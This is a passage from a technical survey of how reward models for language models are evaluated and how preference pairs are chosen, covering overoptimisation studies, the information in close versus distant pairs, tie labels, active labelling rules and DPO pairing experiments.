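*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing strong answers. The two answers in each pair differ in how well they meet a particular user's wishes, but human raters gave both average marks above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model chose correctly 75.94% of the time, and Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicted both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier ones. However, for meeting the user's own criteria, the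 preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. If true quality means satisfying that user, only one answer in each pair belongs in the high tier.

### Similar accuracy, different overoptimisation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested which measures predict the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimising the gold score directly.

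Ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.753 with this share for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Combinations with similar accuracy could still give very different results.

Wen and colleagues then sorted many responses by gold score and built test sets from pairs at different quality levels. The most informative pairs for PPO had a preferred response from near the top and a rejected one from the middle, while those for best-of-n had a preferred response from the middle and a rejected one from lower down. The researchers suggest that accuracy among high-quality responses matters more for PPO because it optimises harder.

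This explanation fits the argument that harder optimisation shifts weight to the top, but the best-of-n result fits it less easily. The best-of-n experiment used n = 1,280, far beyond the point at which the order of the top tenth mattered most in the win-rate calculation. One possible reason is that randomly flipped labels make a reward model less accurate at every level, so accuracy in the middle can also indicate accuracy at the top. This might not hold for a reward model that had learned to favour length. Even for PPO, the best predictor was a comparison between high and middling responses rather than between two excellent ones.

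When Wen and colleagues scored five responses per prompt, the top-heavy measures had no clear advantage:

| Measure | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Reciprocal of the top-scored response's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |

The last measure is 1 if the reward model picks the best response, 1/2 if it picks the second best, and so on. The differences between the last three rows are smaller than most of their reported uncertainties, which range from 0.015 to 0.039. Shang and colleagues likewise saw only modest gains from harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some mistakes about below-average outputs. However, the best of five responses is often not in the top tenth, so this comparison hardly tests the top of the quality range.

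Wen and colleagues also explain why accuracy alone can't predict overoptimisation. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy determines what share of any gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality. Their equations simplify to

real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2))

which gives 50% at an accuracy of 75% and 65% at an accuracy of 80%. Many of their reward models did not follow this curve. With one gold model, trained on unflipped labels, gold scores hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another, trained with 15% of the labels flipped, they fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors must therefore differ in kind as well as in number, and an average over pairs hides this.

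### Variety among the wrong answers

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test set. They used 14 public reward models and 500 competition mathematics problems, and judged true quality by whether the final answer was correct. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and plotted proxy score and true quality against the square root of the KL divergence. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve.

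The table lists several of the test sets and how much of the variation in overoptimisation (r²) each explained for one of the two policies. "Beats all" requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, and "average" is ordinary accuracy over all pairs.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | One pair | 0.03 |
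| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | One pair | 0.50 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer | Beats all | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Beats all | 0.94 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Average | 0.85 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Beats all | 0.94 |
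| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average | 0.89 |

The first row uses the design of the mathematics questions in the original RewardBench. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. Kim and colleagues think that such differences make the solutions in each pair too easy to tell apart. A reward model can rank them correctly by length or style, without judging whether the mathematics is right.

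The strict top-heavy scoring did best here, but the choice of wrong answers made a much larger difference. With the same scoring, replacing three rewordings of one wrong answer with three wrong answers from different models raised r² from 0.21 to 0.92. Switching from the average to "beats all" added only 0.05 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues recommend testing reward models on a wide range of responses. The answers they tested varied in source and style, but they classed each one only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether excellent answers deserve more labels than good ones. The results are evidence against a test set made up only of excellent answers, which would leave out the varied bad ones that best-of-n might select.

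The strict scoring also lost its advantage when Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO. The test sets that best predicted PPO results had an r² above 0.83, while one that explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation under best-of-n had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to PPO's need for a stable training signal, which depends on more than a strict ranking.

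Razin and colleagues add that accuracy on a benchmark's outputs may be misleading if the policy's outputs are very different. But when Wen and colleagues built test sets only from the policy's own responses, the correlation rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO and fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n. The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more than which model had written them.

Test sets use labels too. Finding the best of ten outputs takes at least nine comparisons, so 900 labels cover either 900 prompts with one pair each or 100 prompts with ten outputs each. Wen and colleagues simulated this choice with noisy annotators and a fixed number of comparisons. Using more than two responses per prompt made the test more predictive for best-of-n, but with a small budget the benefit soon faded as the number of responses grew. For PPO, the extra responses had no significant benefit.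 Comparing a few varied outputs for each of many prompts therefore seems better than fully ranking many outputs for a few prompts.

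## What a label teaches at each quality level

A preference label carries the most statistical information when the two outputs are equally good. Such pairs are also the hardest to rank, and their ranking is the least worth knowing. This matters for the high tier because a developer who compares excellent outputs only with each other will have many close pairs.

### The information in one label

Suppose output A leads output B by d points, so that judges prefer A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−d). How far a label moves the estimate of d depends on the slope of the label's log-probability, which is 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins. The slope averages zero, and its variance is

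p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

This variance is the label's Fisher information about d, which measures how precisely data can determine d. With n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). The information falls as the label becomes more predictable, from 0.25 when judges split evenly to 0.09 when 90% of them agree and 0.01 when 99% agree.

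Settling which output is better is a different task. A majority vote picks the better output with 95% confidence once the number of labels reaches about

1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

| Judges who prefer the better output | Lead in points | Information per label | Labels needed to settle the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 65 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 270 |
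| 51% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 6,800 |

The formula is rough for small numbers of labels. Two judges can disagree, so the 90% pair needs a third label, which makes the majority right 97% of the time.

The last two columns are consistent. After 100 labels, the standard error of the lead is 0.20 for the 55% pair and 0.33 for the 90% pair, so the 55% pair's lead is measured more precisely. But that lead is only 0.20, one standard error from zero, while the 90% pair's lead is more than six standard errors from zero.

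Learning which output is better also helps much less for the close pair. If a developer has no idea which output is better and follows a single label, the expected quality of the chosen output rises by d · (p − ½). That is 0.88 points for the 90% pair and 0.01 for the 55% pair, so the close pair provides about one ninetieth of the benefit despite providing 2.75 times as much information.

These counts assume that every label is an independent draw. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates one annotator's inconsistency from lasting disagreement between annotators by comparing how often two annotators differ with how often one annotator gives two different answers to the same question. If 60% of labels favour A, two annotators differ 48% of the time. If each annotator is unsure, one annotator's repeated answers also differ 48% of the time, and more labels average out the noise. But if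 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, one person's repeated answers never differ. Asking the same person again then adds no information, and asking more people reveals only which group is larger. Similarly, if an AI judge always gives the same answer to the same question, repeating the question can't correct its mistakes.

### Refining a model and correcting it

Labels on many pairs jointly determine the weight a reward model gives each feature, so the order of each pair doesn't have to be certain. With one label on each of ten thousand close pairs, the order of nearly every pair would remain in doubt, but the labels together could still establish accurately how much a shared feature matters.

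The information a label gives about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) · z², where z is the difference in that feature between the two outputs. A pair is therefore more informative when its scores are closer and when its outputs differ more in the feature. In the antibiotics example, the reward model scores only length, and it puts E ahead of F by 0.3 points and J ahead of D by 1.2. Comparing D with J gives nearly twelve times as much information about the weight on length as comparing E with F, because D and J differ by 120 words and E and F by only 30. This outweighs the lower p(1 − p) for D and J, which is 0.18 against 0.24 for E and F.

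In a model with a single feature, two outputs with equal scores also have the same feature value, so a label on them gives no information about the feature's weight. The most informative pair in this model is one on which 92% of judges agree. Pairs with close scores are most useful when the outputs are otherwise very different, such as a correct but curt answer and a friendlier one with a small mistake.

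The formula also assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct. The model gives J a 77% chance of beating D, although nearly every competent judge would prefer D. A label for D adds 1.46 to the training loss, compared with 0.55 for a label that E beats F. It also lowers the weight on length, which the E-F label adjusts only slightly. Close pairs help refine a model that is already roughly right, but a confidently wrong model learns more from pairs where it gives one response a high chance of winning.

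A reward model can fit easy pairs without learning much that helps it predict new ones. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of two human preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted a pair's label with and without having trained on it. The model did better on pairs it had seen as the preference margin grew, but in one dataset, PRISM, a larger margin hardly helped on unseen pairs until it became extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would memorise the controversial cases and generalise to the obvious ones. The training objective for PRISM used the users' stated margins, which may have strengthened the effect, but the second dataset showed a similar pattern without that objective.

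Their reward models also relied heavily on which language model had written each answer, and did worse when the same language model had written both. Comparing only the current policy's outputs removes that shortcut. The labels become harder to predict, but the reward model should learn more from them about the outputs themselves.

### How close are high-tier outputs?

The next table shows how close two random outputs from the same tier are, assuming true quality is normally distributed and one standard deviation equals one point of score.

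| Both outputs drawn from | Average lead in points | Judges who agree at that lead | Labels needed to settle the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1.13 | 76% | 8 |
| Low tier (below average) | 0.66 | 66% | 24 |
| Middle tier | 0.41 | 60% | 64 |
| High tier (best tenth) | 0.44 | 61% | 56 |

Two high-tier outputs are much closer in quality than two random ones, but no closer than two from the middle tier. Labels for high-tier pairs are expensive mainly because the tier is narrow, not because it is at the top. If the quality distribution has a heavy upper tail, the best outputs will be further apart. But if quality has a ceiling, as when a question has one complete answer, many of the best outputs will be equally good.

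Recent data also show that labels are unreliable for close pairs. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), panels of eight to ten people compared responses as text and as audio. A single rater matched the panel's choice 49% of the time, no better than chance, for the fifth of text pairs with the narrowest panel preferences, and 78% of the time for the fifth with the widest. On average, the majority settled on the panel's choice after 3.3 raters for the narrow pairs and 2.0 for the wide ones. These numbers measure agreement with the panel, which may itself be wrong. If each member of a panel of nine has a 55% chance of preferring the better output, the majority is right only 62% of the time.

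*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that expert annotators of long answers agreed less when the systems they compared were similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the comparison covered only three clearly different systems.

AI judges are also less reliable when their scores are close. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge agreed with people's choices 46.7% of the time when its scores for two results were within two points, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. People had expressed a clear preference in all of these comparisons, so a small margin doesn't prove that two outputs are equally good, but it does make the judge's choice between them useless as a label.

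Reward models show the pattern as well. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, turned listeners' ratings of speech recordings into preference pairs. Their best reward model ordered 80% of all pairs correctly but got at least 40% of the closest ones wrong. They also trained another kind of reward model with an objective that accounted for the size of the quality gap. On one dataset, this raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 60.7% on pairs at most half a rating point apart. The gain is small, but it shows that some of the difficulty with close pairs can be fixed. Anthropic has also reported that its reward models were less accurate on better outputs.

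### When there is no difference to learn

Two outputs can also be equally good, and then no number of labels will find the better one. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that this is common and that the usual tests of reward models ignore it. They assume that the possible answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality levels, and they measure two abilities separately:

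discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b), given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(r(a) = r(b), given that a and b are equally good)

In practice, scores within a small tolerance ε count as equal. A reward model with low specificity is oversensitive, because it scores equally good outputs differently.

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are correct, since the tournament has singles and doubles events. Skywork V1, a public reward model, gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gives Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. With a tolerance of three points, the model's discriminative ability is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah implies that people would almost certainly prefer the Djokovic answer, though both are correct.

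Even a reward model that orders all unequal outputs correctly can be oversensitive. Suppose adjacent quality levels lie s points apart and the model adds an error to each output's score, spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The errors are too small to put a worse output above a better one, so discriminative ability is perfect. But equally good outputs almost never get exactly the same score. With a tolerance of ε, measured in units of s, Viswanathan and colleagues show that

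discriminative ability between adjacent levels = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At ε = 0.1, the model separates 99.5% of the pairs it should separate, but also 81% of the pairs it should not. If quality has only two levels, rounding the scores to two values, with a cut-off midway between the levels, removes both kinds of error.

Under these assumptions, oversensitivity does not harm best-of-n, which still returns an output from the best level available. The risk is that a policy will learn whatever separates the equal outputs and exaggerate it. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first became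 better at following instructions, then worse, as it filled its answers with hedges. When hedging pairs made up 10% of the data, performance also declined, but less sharply.

The policy learned to hedge because of labels on pairs with no difference in quality. If judges have to choose between two excellent answers and share a slight preference for one style, the reward model learns to reward that style. This is especially likely in the high tier wherever quality has a ceiling.

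Viswanathan and colleagues propose a remedy that works on an existing reward model. It scores each output several times with small random parts of the network switched off, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups outputs whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives every output in a group the same reward. For four public reward models, this raised specificity from 35–45% to 50–79%. Discriminative ability fell by about two points for the two Skywork models, but by 8 and 14 points for the other two. On a stricter test, which requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5%.

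They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested the policies on three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following. Grouped rewards did better than raw rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and made no significant difference in the other 14. With only three runs per setting, the comparisons could miss large losses. In one case, the average score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. In another, grouping raised the score from 39.5% to 45.9%, which was still below the 47.2% the model scored before this training.

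Grouping seems useful against spurious differences, but it also erases small real ones. Razin and colleagues showed that training is slow when a policy's outputs get nearly equal rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping could slow learning, but they argue that the important question is whether the variation in reward comes from differences in quality.

### Letting judges declare a tie

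A more direct approach is to let judges mark two outputs as equally good. The simplest way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each output. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, whereas the loss on a single forced choice keeps falling as the chosen output's score rises further above the other's. Over many labels, forced choices between equal outputs cancel out if judges pick at random, but not if they consistently lean towards longer or more confident answers.

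The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967, gives an idea of how much a tie option helps. A judge prefers A only if A's lead, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. If two outputs are equally good and each wins with probability x, the information in one judgement about their difference in score is

2x(1 − x)²

With no ties, x is ½ and the information is 0.25, as before. If a third of the judgements are ties, it rises to 0.30, because judges who would otherwise have guessed now reveal that they see no difference. If more than 62% are ties, it falls below the 0.25 of a forced choice, because judges are calling ties despite faint preferences that would have helped on average.

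The calculation assumes that all annotators use the same threshold, which is unrealistic. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, possibly because frequent ties hid real differences in quality. A tie option makes the most sense for pairs of strong outputs, where real ties are likely, with checks on annotators who use it far more often than others.

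### Reducing uncertainty everywhere

A developer can also use the information formula to choose which pairs to label. In a reward model with many features, the information from a set of labels is the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) · z zᵀ, summed over the labelled pairs

where z is the vector of feature differences in a pair. Classical optimal design, which statisticians developed for planning experiments, chooses labels that make this matrix large in some sense. D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible feature weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's lead.

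Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that both criteria waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the model estimates one lead as 3 ± 2 points and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, so G-optimal design favours it, although the whole range is above zero. The second range includes zero, so the order is still open. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

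width of the uncertainty − |estimated lead|

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its range. The rule gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it chooses the second.

The new rule provably needs fewer labels than the greedy version of G-optimal design in a simple case with d independent features, each tested by one pair. Every lead is 1 except one, which is a small number ε. The greedy version spreads labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them to settle every pair, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

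On a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, the rule gave higher accuracy than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling, which always labels the pair with the smallest estimated lead, was less accurate at first but caught up. Zhao and Jun also had the reward models choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new rule's choices above those of every alternative at all three label budgets, though some differences were within the margin of error.

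In a synthetic test of their other algorithm, which plans labels in rounds, uncertainty sampling labelled only close pairs and performed far worse than any other method. The test had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and all the hard pairs depended on the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and so learned little about the other features. A developer who labelled only near-equal outputs from the high tier could have the same problem if those outputs differed in only a few ways.

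The rule still aims to get every pair in the right order. In the example with 100 features, half of the 200 labels go to one pair in which the better output leads by 0.1, so only 52.5% of judges would prefer it. Zhao and Jun defend this aim by arguing that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just identify the best one. That is reasonable for a general-purpose evaluator, but harder to justify when the label budget is fixed and the policy will produce only some of the outputs.

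### Asking only what would change the policy

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose queries by whether the answers would change which policy looks best. In their example, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would ask four.

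The method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. It draws several plausible reward functions and trains a candidate policy for each.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in average reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer would reveal the most about that difference, then updates the distribution.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the method's policy for one robot fell short of the best possible reward by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random queries and 13.3 for queries that reduced uncertainty about the reward everywhere. For the other robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The method's reward models were accurate where accuracy affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more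 accurate overall.

The results were less consistent when the reward models were neural networks and each task used 1,400 comparisons. The method learned faster than random queries on average across eight standard movement tasks, but did worse on a few. It also took about four times as much computing time, because it had to train the candidate policies.

Applied to language models, the principle favours outputs that the candidate policies produce at different rates. If q(y) is the true quality of output y, the difference in average quality between two policies is

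Σ (π₁(y) − π₂(y)) · q(y), summed over all outputs y

In the antibiotics example, one candidate could be best-of-10 with the current scores and the other best-of-10 with I and J moved to the bottom. The first candidate returns I 38% of the time and D 27% of the time. The second almost never returns I and returns D 62% of the time. A label comparing D with I therefore helps decide between the two candidates. Both almost never return F, so a label comparing E with F is nearly useless for this decision, even though p(1 − p) is higher for that pair than for D and I.

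Training a separate language model for every plausible reward function would take a lot of compute. A version that needs less could fit several reward models to the same labels, find the output each one scores highest among the same samples, and collect labels where those outputs differ. Close pairs of excellent outputs would often be among the last labeled, because confusing them barely changes the average quality of any policy.

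However, such a method can target only comparisons on which the reward models disagree. The first four labels in the antibiotics example are all consistent with longer answers being better. If every plausible reward model favours length, every candidate policy will return I and J, and labelling either will appear to add no information. Part of the budget should therefore go to comparing the highest-scoring outputs with ordinary good ones, even when all the reward models agree about them.

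## Comparing strong outputs with each other or with weaker ones

Each preference label compares two outputs, so a developer who wants more labels on high-tier outputs can pair them with each other or with weaker ones. If 10% of a policy's outputs are high-tier, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one of them and only 1% contain two. Most experiments that vary the pairing favour comparing high-tier outputs with weaker ones. But nearly all of these experiments train a policy directly on the pairs, so they are less useful as evidence about reward models.

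### Seven points on the score scale

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew 200 outputs per prompt from a policy and scored them with a public reward model, ArmoRM. For each prompt they kept seven outputs: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below it. They turned each of the 21 possible pairings into a DPO dataset, with the higher-scoring output as the preferred one, and trained four language models on each dataset. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

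Pairing outputs at μ + 2σ with outputs at μ − 2σ gave the best result in most cases, and no pairing made a model worse. The best pairing raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 23.75% to 48.18%, while pairing two strong outputs, μ + 2σ and μ + σ, raised it to only 34.63%.

A second round with 400 outputs per prompt shows the pattern more fully. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

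| Rejected output | Highest-scoring output preferred | Output at μ + 2σ preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

When the preferred output was the highest-scoring one, results were about the same whether the rejected output was average or bad. They got worse only when the rejected output was also strong or was the worst of the 400.

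The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest therefore works less well when there are many samples per prompt. Win rates were 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0% with 5, 20, 60 and 400 outputs per prompt. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss. They also argue that the score gap between the two extremes grows like 2σ · √(2 · log n), which saturates the logarithmic loss. This would require the loss to contain ArmoRM's scores, but DPO's loss contains only the policy's log-ratios, which start at zero for every output. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 outputs is often obviously broken, so the policy can tell the pair apart without learning what makes an answer good.

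Their remedy is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random outputs and prefer the highest-scoring of all n. With this pairing, win rates rose almost steadily as n increased to 200. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2σ below the mean, well within the range where the table's values barely change.

All these positions are proxy scores, and ArmoRM also supplied the labels. In the antibiotics example, the same procedure would label J, the worst answer, as better than H. An independent judge shown that pair would choose H, and that label would correct the reward model's largest error. Answers far apart in proxy score can be close in quality or ranked in the wrong order, so it matters a great deal whether the label comes from a judge or from the scores that selected the pair.

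### Learning from two weak outputs

If the gap in quality between two outputs matters so much, neither may need to be excellent. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from this gap even when both outputs are worse than what it already produces.

The first test used a quality that can be counted, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1.

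This supports the hypothesis but also shows a danger. The pairs showed which direction to move in, but not how far to go. If readers prefer three headings to two but would hate 81, only a comparison that includes an answer with far too many headings can correct the policy.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a public model that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from preferences. They always labeled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one's, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

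Geng and colleagues paired answers from seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 combinations. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The policy ended up worse than before only when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. In these two pairings, both models were much stronger than the policy. During training the policy became less likely to produce either model's answers, and the researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

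They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let α be the cosine similarity between a classifier's weights and the correct ones. A student with similarity α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with similarity α_c to those of a weaker teacher with α_r. It improves, given enough dimensions and a suitable training length, if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With many dimensions the overlap is usually close to zero, so even two poor teachers can help. But the left-hand side shrinks as the student improves. The factor 1 − α₀² is 0.75 for a student that is right 67% of the time and about 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. By this reasoning, pairs of weak outputs lose most of their value as a policy gets good.

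### Likely winners, likely losers and random pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing which pair of answers to label. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each write an answer. An ensemble of 20 small reward models predicts the score of each answer, and the spread of their predictions gives each score a plausible range. A rule picks two answers, an AI judge marks both out of five, and the ensemble trains on all the labels collected so far before the next batch of prompts.

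The rules work as follows:

- Random selection takes any two answers.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different answer comes out on top, which usually yields two likely winners.
- MaxMinLCB takes the answer with the best worst-case chance against its toughest rival, and pairs it with that rival. This also yields two likely winners.
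- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one set of draws and the lowest from another, a likely winner and a likely loser.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest distance between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's.
- MaxMin has the judge mark all 30 answers and takes the best and the worst.
- InfoMax takes the pair whose chance of winning the ensemble is least sure about.
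- DeltaQwen, which follows Geng and colleagues, always prefers a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 0.6-billion one and needs no judge.

Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The table gives the judge's average marks and the percentage-point gains of the policies on four benchmarks and of the reward models on RewardBench 2.

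| Rule | Mark, preferred | Mark, rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

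Pairs of two likely winners did worse than random pairs on both measures. The same was true with three other sets of prompts, though with one of them the difference for reward models was tiny. Pairing a likely winner with a likely loser helped policies most, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

For reward models, random pairs came much closer to the best rules. Over five repeat runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, about as much as random pairs gained in the main comparison. Across the four sets of prompts, the average gains were 28 points for random pairs, 31 for DRTS and 32 for DeltaUCB. Wide pairs probably help reward models only a little.

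The last two rows suggest that diversity matters more to a reward model than the gap in quality between answers. InfoMax chose pairs with a gap of only half a mark and still trained a slightly better reward model than random selection. DeltaQwen's pairs had a wide gap, but its reward model was by far the worst. Its answers always came from the same two language models, so the reward model could succeed by recognising which one wrote each answer, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in human preference data. DTS and MaxMinLCB also lacked diversity, because their pairs rarely included a weak answer. Melikidze and colleagues also conclude that diversity is more desirable for reward models than a difference in quality.

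When only the 15 largest language models wrote answers for DRTS, the policy's gain fell from 11.2 to 1.7 points. With the five largest and the five smallest, the gain was 9.0 points. Even a rule that selects for the widest gap helps little if every available output is strong.

How much strong pairs hurt depends partly on the training method. Under SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores outputs by their average log-probability per token, policies gained 16.6 points from random pairs, 10.3 from DTS and 18.1 from DRTS. Under IPO, another variant, they gained slightly more from DTS (12.8) than from random pairs (12.3). They gained less than one point from MaxMinLCB under either method.

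### The quality of the preferred output

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the gap is mostly a side issue and that the preferred output's own quality decides the result. Their main theorem assumes that the preferred and rejected outputs come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. If a pair consists of outputs a and b, the chance that a is the preferred one is then

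π_w(a) · π_l(b) / (π_w(a) · π_l(b) + π_w(b) · π_l(a))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(π_w/π_l) as the score. DPO fits β · log(π/π₀) to that score, so the policy it converges to is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

An output gains probability if it is more common among preferred outputs than among rejected ones. Pan and colleagues infer that the policy can't get much better than the preferred outputs. If β = 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference policy, the formula gives exactly π_w, the distribution of preferred outputs.

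But developers typically set β between 0.03 and 0.1, and the exponent can then push the policy's average quality above that of the preferred outputs. Suppose true quality is uniform between 0 and 1, each preferred output is the better of two random ones, and the rejected outputs are ordinary draws. The preferred outputs average 0.67, but at β = 0.1 the formula gives a policy that averages 0.92. The theorem of Pan and colleagues is therefore compatible with the finding of Geng and colleagues that policies can surpass the outputs they learn from. The exponent also magnifies mistakes. If the labels make an output's ratio 20% too high, its odds rise about sixfold at the same β.

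Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which rejected outputs would be ideal, and note that earlier work disagrees about whether to maximise the contrast or keep it fine-grained. If the preferred outputs come from the reference policy and π* is the desired policy, their answer is

π_l(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π₀(y) / π*(y))^β

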